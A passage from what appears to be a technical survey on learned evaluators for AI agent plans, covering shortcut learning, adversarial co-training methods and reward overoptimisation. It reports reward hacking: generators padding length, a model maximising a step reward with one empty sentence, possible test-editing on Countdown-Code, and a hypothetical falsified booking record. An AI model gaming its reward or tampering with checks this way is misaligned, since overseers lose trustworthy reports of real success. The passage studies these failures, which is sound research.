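Suppose 98% of the travel company's employees write times as "18:10" and 98% of generated plans write "6:10 PM". The company's format then raises the ideal log-odds by 3.89, and the generator's format lowers them by 3.89. With the first generator from the earlier travel table, a missed connection (C) in the company's format scores −2.08 + 3.89 = 1.81, while a cheap, valid trip (A) in the generator's format scores 0.69 − 3.89 = −3.20.

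The shortcut also weakens the training signal for quality, as the waiting times did in the 400-step plans. Learning to recognise the kind of plan lowers the loss by 0.21 when the formats are the same, but by only 0.018 when they differ.

In Xu and Denil's robot experiments, described earlier, the shapes of surrounding objects offered the discriminator a shortcut of this kind.

Planners can learn shortcuts too. Xia and colleagues used five different rules to change how ALFWorld's instructions described the available actions. The success rate of AgentGym, a planner trained on the original version, fell from 61.9% to between 5.9% and 49.2%. The success rate of an untuned planner guided by their evaluator stayed between 48.5% and 54.5%. Part of this stability may come from the untuned planner, which had never trained on the original wording, so the result does not prove that the evaluator is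 free of shortcuts.

Some training recipes allow such shortcuts more easily than others. In ARMAP, the same language model produces the positives and the negatives, which removes many differences in style. But the model is prompted to fail only for the negatives, and that prompt can leave traces, such as the attempt to connect a painting to a kitchen. In DGAP, generated actions receive both high and low labels, so the evaluator cannot infer the score just from recognizing that an action was generated.

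Developers can test for shortcuts with *style-matched pairs*, in which both plans have the same format, length and wording apart from one fault. An evaluator that relies on style will do no better than guessing on these pairs. Plan-RewardBench's minimal edits serve this purpose, and in six of its seven groups the average lengths of good and bad trajectories differ by at most about 5%. In the seventh, which covers unsafe requests, bad trajectories are 83% longer on average, so an evaluator might score well just by preferring shorter ones.

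Best-of-N provides a similar test because all the candidates come from one planner and have much the same style. An evaluator that only recognised style would do no better than random sampling. ARMAP's evaluator raised Phi3.8B's score on the seen science tasks from 10.0 to 20.0, so it must have learned more than style. It may still have learned something superficial, such as that trajectories containing error messages usually fail.

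Another test is to train the evaluator on one model's bad plans and measure its accuracy on another's. A large drop suggests the evaluator has learned the first model's habits, although the second model may simply make different mistakes. Plan-RewardBench used different models to label its pairs and to generate its trajectories. However, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Max and Qwen-Plus helped produce its trajectories or edits and were also among the evaluators it tested, so they were not tested on entirely unfamiliar material.

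The developer can also train on edited plans and keep natural failures for testing. If the travel evaluator reliably detects connection times that a program has shortened but misses the impossible ones that agents book themselves, it has learned to recognise the program's edits.

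## Training the evaluator and the generator together

A fixed set of negatives works as long as the evaluator scores plans like those it trained on. If the developer uses the scores to train the generator, the generator's plans change and the negatives no longer resemble them. *Co-training* updates the two models in turn, each against the latest version of the other. Generative adversarial imitation used co-training on simulated control tasks. Four recent methods use it with language models, but they all score written answers or the reasoning that precedes them, not plans that an agent carries out step by step in an environment.

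### How a fixed evaluator goes stale

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, a method whose discriminator is small enough to read. It scores chatbot responses using eight features: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from a separate language model, the shares of five topics, and length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, with 44 coefficients in total. A response's score is the logarithm of the estimated probability that it is a demonstration.

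The generator was Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adult users and half for children. The researchers first trained the generator to copy the demonstrations (*supervised fine-tuning*). They then fitted one discriminator per audience, froze both and trained the generator on their scores. Both discriminators had large positive coefficients on length, and the average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Eventually a random demonstration outscored a random generated response only 8% of the time.

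When the discriminators were refitted on recent responses throughout training, response length stayed near 648 tokens and that figure stayed near 54%. Another language model judged quality by comparing each trained generator's responses with those of the original Qwen model. Excluding ties, the fine-tuned generator won 79.0% of comparisons. Further training against frozen discriminators lowered this to 58.1%, and further training against refitted ones raised it to 85.8%.

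Refitting the discriminators mattered much less when Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features. The generator's win rate was 83.7% with frozen discriminators and 84.6% with refitted ones. So a fixed evaluator can remain effective if none of its features are easy to exploit, but nobody can check a large neural network for such features by reading its coefficients.

### One round of co-training

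The details vary, but a round has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The generator writes several plans for each instruction in a batch.
2. **Label.** In the simplest version, real plans are positives and the new plans are negatives. Some methods apply a check that lets good generated plans count as positives.
3. **Update the evaluator.** It trains on the labelled plans, usually mixed with plans from earlier rounds.
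4. **Update the generator.** The evaluator scores the new plans, and reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

For the last step, all four methods use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares plans written for the same instruction. If their scores are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the standard version gives plan $i$ the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}.$$

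Training makes the generator more likely to write plans with a positive weight and less likely to write plans with a negative weight. Suppose the travel agent writes four plans for the Lisbon trip, and they score 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Their weights are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. As with the ranking loss, any constant added to the scores of all the plans for an instruction cancels out.

A drawback of the division is that scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same weights as before, even if the differences are only noise. Cai and colleagues, whose method appears below, leave the division out because they found that it biased training. All four methods also penalise the generator for moving far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

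### R-AIRL, step by step

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies co-training to *reasoning traces*, the written steps that lead to an answer. Its method, reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (R-AIRL), uses training data made up of questions, each with an expert's trace and answer.

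Training starts with a 250-step warm-up in which only the evaluator learns. Without it, the generator's first updates would be based on the more or less arbitrary scores of an untrained evaluator.

The labels are the most important part of the design. To keep the evaluator from simply recognising the expert's style, R-AIRL puts both kinds of writing on both sides:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
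| Expert's writing | Original traces | Corrupted traces |
| Generator's writing | Traces whose answer matches the expert's | Traces whose answer differs |

For arithmetic questions, a program corrupts an expert trace by flipping a sign, changing a number, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For medical and science questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. Labels can still be wrong, because a generated trace that reaches the right answer through a mistaken step can count as a positive.

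These labels also keep the evaluator from scoring every input the same, which is what an ordinary discriminator does at the end of successful training. Wrong answers and corrupted traces remain negatives however good the generator becomes, so the evaluator always has negatives to separate from positives.

Training continues for 400 rounds after the warm-up, with eight traces per question and three evaluator updates for each generator update. The extra updates stop the evaluator from falling behind the generator and giving noisy scores. Two *replay buffers*, one for positives and one for negatives, hold the 50 most recent batches. Each evaluator update samples from them, which keeps the evaluator from fitting only the generator's latest outputs. The method also limits extreme scores, but in an ablation the choice of limit had no clear effect.

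The score is the classifier's log-odds. Despite its name, R-AIRL does not use AIRL's correction for the generator's probability, so in the ideal case the score is a density ratio between the two pools of traces. The researchers tried scoring only the last token, every fifteenth token, and every token. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with the last-token version, with supervised fine-tuning, and with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers directly.

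| Questions | Generator | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Medicine (MedReason) | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
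| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats fine-tuning in seven of the nine rows, but only the maths gains clearly exceed the margins of error, which are about two points on each figure. Rewarding correct answers does better in every row.

On GSM8K, checking whether an answer matches the expert's amounts to marking it against an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as free of external verifiers. In an ablation with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 56% when the labels took answers into account and 31% when they did not.

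Adding the corrupted traces left the generator's accuracy at 56% to 58% but improved the evaluator. The chance that a correct trace outscored an incorrect one rose from 77% to 85%, and the correlation between score and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

### One model as generator and critic

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, produce labels without checking whether answers are correct. Their method, RARO, trains a single language model in two roles. As the generator, it reasons and then answers a question. As the critic, it reads the question with one expert answer and one generated answer, reasons about them, and either identifies one as the expert's or declares a tie.

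On a maths task, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. The generator gets 1 if the critic mistakenly picks the generated answer and 0.6 for a tie. A critic that is less than 55% sure therefore gets a higher expected reward by declaring a tie than by guessing. Each update trains both roles on a mixed batch, and half of the critic's pairs come from a buffer of all earlier answers. Each training step took 15% to 32% longer than when a program checked the answers, and training needed more steps.

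Comparing answers in pairs gives the critic a reference point. If the critic scores one answer at a time, its scores become close to random once the generator's answers resemble the expert's, and the generator is then trained with those scores as its reward.

RARO's generators were Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The smallest reached 54.4% accuracy on Countdown, a variant of the Game of 24, compared with 40.7% for fine-tuning and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with an answer checker. The table gives results for DeepMath, a set of harder maths problems, and for writing poems, where GPT-5 compared each poem with a published one.

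| Model size | DeepMath: best other method without a checker | DeepMath: RARO | DeepMath: with a checker | Poems preferred to the published one: best other method | Poems preferred to the published one: RARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| 3B | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 6.6 | 17.2 |
| 7B | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 |

The maths results may also be partly due to the expert's answers acting as an implicit answer key. If both answers in a pair are 42, the critic cannot tell them apart and should declare a tie, which earns the generator a reward of 0.6. The generator can therefore earn a reward reliably by matching the expert's answer, even though no label marks answers as correct. Poetry has no equivalent answer key. The gains there are large compared with the other methods, but they depend on one language model's preferences and a test set of 256 poems.

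### A separate and larger judge

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) return to the simplest labels in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their evaluator, which they call a judge, takes a question and one answer without its reasoning, and estimates the probability that the answer comes from the reference set. This probability is the generator's score. The judge is a separate model, so it can be much larger than the generator. Both come from the Qwen3 family.

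They tested the method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), on three tasks whose answers a program can check. The first is multiplying four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, the generator has to solve an arithmetic puzzle by editing a small program. The third is deriving a molecule's formula from SMILES, a text notation for its structure. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

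| Task | Fine-tuning | Reward for correct answers | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 (0.6B) | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 (1.7B) | 87.8 (32B) |
| Molecular formula | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) |

With the larger judges, RAL matched the answer checker on two tasks and beat it on the third. However, Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the baselines, and simple fine-tuning did best on molecules. They suggest that a judge can do better than a checker when all the answers to a question are wrong. The checker gives them all zero, so the generator learns nothing, while the judge can still score a nearly correct answer above one that is far off. On the multiplication task, higher scores were indeed associated with smaller numerical errors.

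The hardest test of RAL was writing abstracts for grant applications from the title alone, with a 32-billion-parameter generator and a 235-billion-parameter judge. Evaluators saw a real abstract beside a generated one and had to identify the generated one. Language models were wrong 35% of the time when the generated abstract came from RAL, and at most 4% of the time when it came from a baseline. People with biomedical training were wrong 55% of the time for RAL, compared with 44% for the generator before training. The 55% has a margin of error of nine points, so the improvement for human readers is uncertain.

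This test rewards abstracts for resembling real ones, which doesn't necessarily make them good. The later abstracts cite preliminary findings and build hypotheses on them, but the generator was given only a title, so it must have invented the findings. Real abstracts report findings, so a judge trained to recognise real abstracts rewards text that appears to report findings.

### Cycling

An evaluator trained only against the latest generator can make the generator cycle through the same plans. Of the company's real bookings, 60% are plan A (cheap and valid), 35% are plan B (expensive) and 5% are plan C (missed connection). The table gives the ideal log-odds for each plan, assuming the generator moves almost entirely to the highest-scoring plan in each round.

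| Source of negatives | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting generator: 30% A, 30% B, 40% C | 0.69 | 0.15 | −2.08 |
| After one round: 98% A, 1% B, 1% C | −0.49 | 3.56 | 1.61 |
| After two rounds: 1% A, 98% B, 1% C | 4.09 | −1.03 | 1.61 |
| All of these in equal parts | 0.33 | −0.21 | −1.03 |

The starting scores push the generator to plan A. The generator then makes plan A more often than people do, so the refitted evaluator gives it the lowest score, and the generator moves to plan B. The next refit sends it back to plan A. The plan with the missed connection scores well in both later rounds because the generator has almost stopped making it. An evaluator trained on negatives from every round ranks the plans correctly, as the last row shows. Smaller generator updates would also reduce the swings.

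Cai and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained RARO without its replay buffer. After about 300 steps the critic's reward began to swing violently, and the critic ended up declaring ties, which stopped the generator from improving. They removed other parts of the method too, one at a time, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Effect on training |
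|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 | Steady improvement |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 | Oscillation, then collapse |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9 | Critic always declares a tie |
| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9 | Generator's rewards vary widely |
| No tie option | 38.6 | – |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4 | – |

Each accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the last two drops could be due to chance. The evidence for the replay buffer and a critic that reasons is stronger, since removing either also visibly changed training.

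Replay does not remove every oscillation. In the poetry experiment, both roles' rewards kept swinging even with a replay buffer. Bou and colleagues used replay for the grant abstracts and saw the judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fall and recover. Its accuracy on old abstracts stayed high, so it could still recognise the generator's earlier tricks.

### Scores that carry no information

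If the evaluator gets too far ahead of the generator, it scores every generated answer near zero, and GRPO has almost no score differences to learn from. Bou and colleagues guard against this by skipping the judge's updates when its recent accuracy rises above a threshold, up to a maximum number of skips in a row. R-AIRL updates its evaluator three times per round to keep it from lagging behind the generator. A developer therefore has to monitor which model is ahead instead of copying a fixed ratio of updates from another project.

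Scores can also go flat because the generator has succeeded. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that PARED's signal weakens as the generator's output gets closer to the demonstrations. RARO's critic eventually declared a tie in about 70% of cases. But a discriminator's scores may still be informative when it is right only half the time. In the multiplication experiment, the judge's accuracy approached 50%, but its scores still favoured answers with smaller errors.

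Scoring every token caused a different failure in R-AIRL. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, accuracy was 38.4% when the evaluator scored every token and 85.8% when it scored only the last one. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the gap to errors at individual tokens, which add noise to the generator's reward. They also saw scores rise during training without a lasting gain in accuracy, so a rising score is not evidence of progress.

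They kept the version with the best validation accuracy as the final model. Cai and colleagues also selected by validation results, and Bou and colleagues reported the best accuracy that each model reached on the held-out set. For maths, picking the best result this way requires the correct answers that training was supposed to do without, and it can hide a later collapse. Wiliński and colleagues reported the final version of each PARED model.

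### Loss of variety

A generator trained against a fixed evaluator may come to produce mostly one kind of answer that scores well. Bou and colleagues showed this with research abstracts. The reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the generator's instruction did not mention a field. The fixed evaluator, Claude Haiku 4.5, received a real abstract alongside each generated one and had information that the real ones were biomedical. The scores it gave rose steadily during training, and by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.

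With a co-trained 14-billion-parameter judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first and then returned to about its starting level. The density ratio explains why co-training can help. When the generator produces many oyster abstracts, the topic becomes strong evidence that an abstract was generated, and the judge scores oyster abstracts lower after its next update. The same mechanism causes cycling, so the size of the updates matters. The experiment does not show how much of the difference between the two judges came from co-training, because they also used different models and compared abstracts in different ways.

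### Using the evaluator after training

The final evaluator from co-training may be bad at choosing plans. In the travel table, the evaluator trained only on the last generator's negatives ranks the plan with the missed connection above a valid but expensive trip. It may still have been useful as a training signal, because its purpose in that round was to correct what the generator was doing too often.

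R-AIRL has the best evidence of a useful final evaluator. Using the evaluator's score for best-of-N selection, with 16 answers per question, beat choosing randomly among the same answers in 26 of 27 combinations of question set, generator and scoring method. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the generator that every-token scoring had damaged, and the result of 55.7% was still below the 70.1% from fine-tuning. With last-token scoring, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 6.4.

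The evaluators also worked on answers from a generator they had not trained with. Fanconi and colleagues used evaluators built on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to choose among answers from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points, including when the evaluator had trained on a different question set. The scores therefore probably reflected more than patterns specific to the last generator the evaluators trained with.

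They also tested whether a sudden drop in score shows where reasoning goes wrong. After inserting one error into a correct maths trace, they found the largest drop within seven tokens of the error in up to 86.1% of cases, 30.1 points above chance. However, the inserted errors were changed operators and numbers, and the evaluator had trained on the same kind of corruption, so the result is weaker evidence that score drops can locate mistakes a generator makes by itself.

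RARO's critic can choose among answers through a knockout tournament, with four votes on each pair. With 16 answers per problem, the tournament raised DeepMath accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest. The critic was trained only on pairs that included an expert answer, but it also worked on tournament pairs, which had none. The tournament helped much less on poetry, where the largest model's poems beat the published ones 25.0% of the time with or without it.

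For PARED, Wiliński and colleagues tested only a discriminator fitted once, without co-training. It ranked demonstrations above generated responses 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 generated responses, its choice beat a random one in only 58.2% of non-tied comparisons. The researchers suggest that the 16 responses were too alike for selection to help much. The gap may also arise because the discriminator was trained on labels of origin, not quality, and all 16 responses had the same origin.

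Bou and colleagues treat their judge as a training signal and note that a developer can discard it after training. Its scores correlate with numerical errors, which suggests that it could rank answers, at least on multiplication.

### From answers to agent plans

R-AIRL's most effective component does not carry over directly to plans. A maths question has one short answer to compare, but a traveller may have two equally good flights to Lisbon, and checking plans against the past booking would label one of them a negative. The company could instead check whether each plan gets the traveller to the meeting. The labels would then reflect quality, but the company would need to execute or simulate every sampled plan in every round.

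A comparative critic doesn't need this check because it can compare a generated plan directly with a past booking. But in a long plan, small differences like the waiting times in the 400-step example may let the critic identify the company's booking almost every time. If the critic never judges the two to be tied, the generator gets no training signal.

Countdown-Code is the closest to an agent task, because the generator edits files and could also edit the test that checks its solution. Editing the test would be like falsifying the booking record. Bou and colleagues saw little tampering. Their generator had not previously been trained on examples of cheating, unlike the generator in an earlier study that found tampering on the same task.

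## What goes wrong when plans are chosen for their scores

An evaluator can be accurate on average and still lead an agent to choose bad plans. The agent acts on the highest-scoring plan, which may score highest because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. Comparing more plans raises the chance of finding a good plan, but also of finding an overrated one. Overrating has four causes: random errors in the scores, plans unlike any in the training data, wrong predictions by the world model, and drift in a planner that trains on the scores.

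### Random errors

Suppose the travel agent proposes many equally good itineraries, and the evaluator's score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent books the itinerary with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. The table gives the expected size of that error, with optimisation pressure measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of itineraries.

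| Candidates | Optimisation pressure (bits) | Expected overrating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 3.9 |

For large $N$, the overrating grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. It does no harm in this example because every itinerary is equally good, but it would matter if the agent booked only when the winning score exceeded a fixed threshold.

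If the itineraries also differ in quality, selection favours both good plans and lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the proportions for a score $s$ that equals the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both are normal and have a mean of 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

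When quality and error both have variance 1, the best of 100 itineraries scores about 3.5 on average, split evenly between real quality and error (about 1.8 each). With errors of this kind, a higher score still means a better plan on average, so adding candidates always helps.

That conclusion does not hold if a few errors are much larger than the rest. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), such heavy-tailed errors can make reinforcement learning fail even when it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

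### Plans unlike any in training

Plan D, the falsified booking record, never appeared in training, so the evaluator extrapolates its score from ordinary bookings. Suppose the evaluator has learned from fares between £60 and £400 that every £100 saved adds one unit to the score. Plan D costs nothing and its record is marked "confirmed", so a straight-line extrapolation scores it 0.6 higher than an otherwise identical booking at £60. Another evaluator with the same training loss might score it far lower.

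This error doesn't average out over many plans, because every plan of kind D gets much the same score. If that score is the highest, the agent chooses a plan of kind D whenever the planner proposes one. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher because longer answers were better throughout its training data. Selecting answers by score then favours ones so long that extra length has stopped improving them.

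### Wrong predictions by the world model

An evaluator may correctly score a predicted result even though the prediction is wrong. Suppose the world model predicts that a traveller who lands in Madrid at 13:10 will catch a 13:25 connection to Lisbon. The evaluator gives the plan a high score because arriving in Lisbon on time is good. A planner that compares many connections will tend to pick those where the world model most underestimates the walk between gates. A better evaluator would not help, because it would receive the same wrong prediction.

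### Drift

Best-of-N selection leaves the planner unchanged and makes any particular plan at most $N$ times as likely as before. If the planner proposes plan D once in a million attempts, an agent that keeps the highest-scoring of 100 plans will choose it at most once in 10,000 times.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit because each update starts from the planner that the previous update produced. If every update doubles the odds of plan D, 20 updates raise its probability from one in a million to about one in two, and 30 raise it to 99.9%. Most of the planner's proposals are then of a kind the evaluator never trained on. PARED's generator drifted in this way when its discriminators were frozen.

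Training can reinforce plan D only after the policy has produced it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers in reinforcement learning, makes the general point that a policy can exploit a systematic error only if it can reach whatever triggers that error.

### The curve of true reward against score

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how true quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Because human judgments would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model's responses for the proxy's score and recorded the gold model's score.

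The gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model to the optimised one. For best-of-N, this divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 3.6 nats for 100 candidates and 8.2 for 10,000. The gold score's gain fitted these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

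The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss. The best-of-N formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The gain returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

They suggest that random errors explain the difference between $\alpha$ and the slope of the proxy's own score, and that responses outside the training distribution explain most of $\beta$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

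Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in gold score, so equal KL divergence does not indicate equal optimisation pressure across the two methods. Their plots of gold score against proxy score were much more similar.

The gold model is also only a model of human preferences, so the experiment measures the proxy's errors but not how far the gold score differs from what people want.

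Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the study with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They asked how much true improvement a given amount of training data can support. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain cannot exceed

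$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithmic term, stronger selection cannot raise the limit. More data raises it only slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by 37%.

In the experiments, the highest gold score each proxy reached grew about as the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The data therefore strongly support slow growth but barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$.

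### Plans that work only in the world model

Robot control provides the clearest evidence on world models because a simulator can show what a plan would have done. In *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) gave their planner the exact reward function but made it learn how the environment responds to actions, so any overrating of plans came from the learned predictions. After five episodes of training on Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the planner found action sequences whose predicted rewards were far above the rewards they earned.

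Their remedy was to penalise predictions unlike the recorded data. With $r$ for the reward and $E$ for the energy of a step from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ by action $a_t$, the planner maximises

$$\sum_t \left[r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\,E(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The energy function needs no generated negatives. Training adds random noise to recorded steps and adjusts the energy so that its slope leads from each noisy step back to the original.

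The penalty kept predicted rewards close to real ones. With a stronger set of world models trained for 300 episodes, it raised the average return on Half-cheetah from 10,955 to 13,052. Returns varied widely, with standard deviations of about 2,800 both with and without the penalty. Boney and colleagues saw no improvement on three tasks with fewer action dimensions.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports the same problem in three published world models. The planner must reach the situation shown in a goal image, and each plan is scored by its predicted distance to the goal. The usual search, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 with the best scores. It then samples new sequences similar to those 30, and repeats the process for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round.

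On a task called Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance kept falling throughout the first 30 rounds. Of the 122 problems that the search had solved in at least one round, the final plan failed on 64. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems already solved in seven combinations, and on at most 8% in the other six.

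They also measured how selection came to depend less on plan quality and more on prediction error. On Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs after 10 rounds, compared with 44% after 20 rounds.

Most of the problem on Wall came from one mistake in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The world model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After the world model was fine-tuned on corrected positions, planning with it succeeded 82% of the time.

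Tian and colleagues reached 76% without correcting the data, by checking whether each plan's actions matched its predicted states. A small network estimates which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions differ from the estimate. The check brought no significant gain on tasks where few solved problems had been lost, and on one of these tasks success fell from 67% to 52%.

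Feedback from the environment limits these errors. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first observation succeeded in 23% of episodes when it predicted five steps ahead and 36% when it predicted thirty. Observing the real outcome and replanning after every action raised these rates to 30% and 52%, respectively. Replanning can also make a faulty search harder to detect. On Wall, the cross-entropy method succeeded 88% of the time after a second plan, partly because the standard procedure stopped each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorated.

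### Current evaluators under best-of-N and tree search

The rise and fall still occurs with stronger language models. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, generated up to 512 answers per question with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and chose among them with a general-purpose reward model. They compared this with choosing the most typical answer, using a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. A large prediction error marks an unusual answer. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

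| Questions | Reward model, best result at any N | Reward model, N = 512 | Most typical answer, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 |

At 512 candidates, ignoring the reward model's score worked better than following it on all three sets. This supports Yu and colleagues' explanation that the highest-scoring answers were unusual ones that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. But the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard is extreme, and the experiment used a small language model and a reward model that was not specialised in reasoning.

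With other evaluators, results keep improving as candidates are added, at least over the range tested. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.8% with 32 candidates to 79.0% with 128 when the judge was a trained verifier that works as an agent. With an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model as the judge, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.0%. The two judges used different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of working as an agent.

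*SWE-World* (2026) compares three evaluators of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its own evaluator raised the success rate from 55.0% for a single attempt to 68.2% when it chose among eight. The other two reached 59.4% and 59.6%. One stopped helping at about five attempts, and results with the other fluctuated from the third attempt onward. Choosing among eight attempts applies only 3 bits of optimisation pressure, so a steady rise over that range is weak evidence of what would happen under much stronger selection.

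In tree search, a single mistaken low score for an unfinished plan can also make the search discard every good way of finishing it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares evaluator-guided search with independently sampling the same number of complete solutions. Guided search did better at small sample sizes but worse at large ones. The disadvantage was greater on hard problems and on problems unlike those in the evaluator's training data.

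### Current evaluators under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning optimizes for the score more strongly, and the results range from losing part of the gains to complete failure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models on medical and science questions with two evaluators of different accuracy. The weaker evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority vote of a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker evaluator peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger evaluator was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

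Evaluators that score single steps of reasoning have failed more severely. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on competition maths problems, using only a step evaluator's scores as the reward. With one evaluator, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write only a single introductory sentence, which contained no mathematics and therefore no errors.

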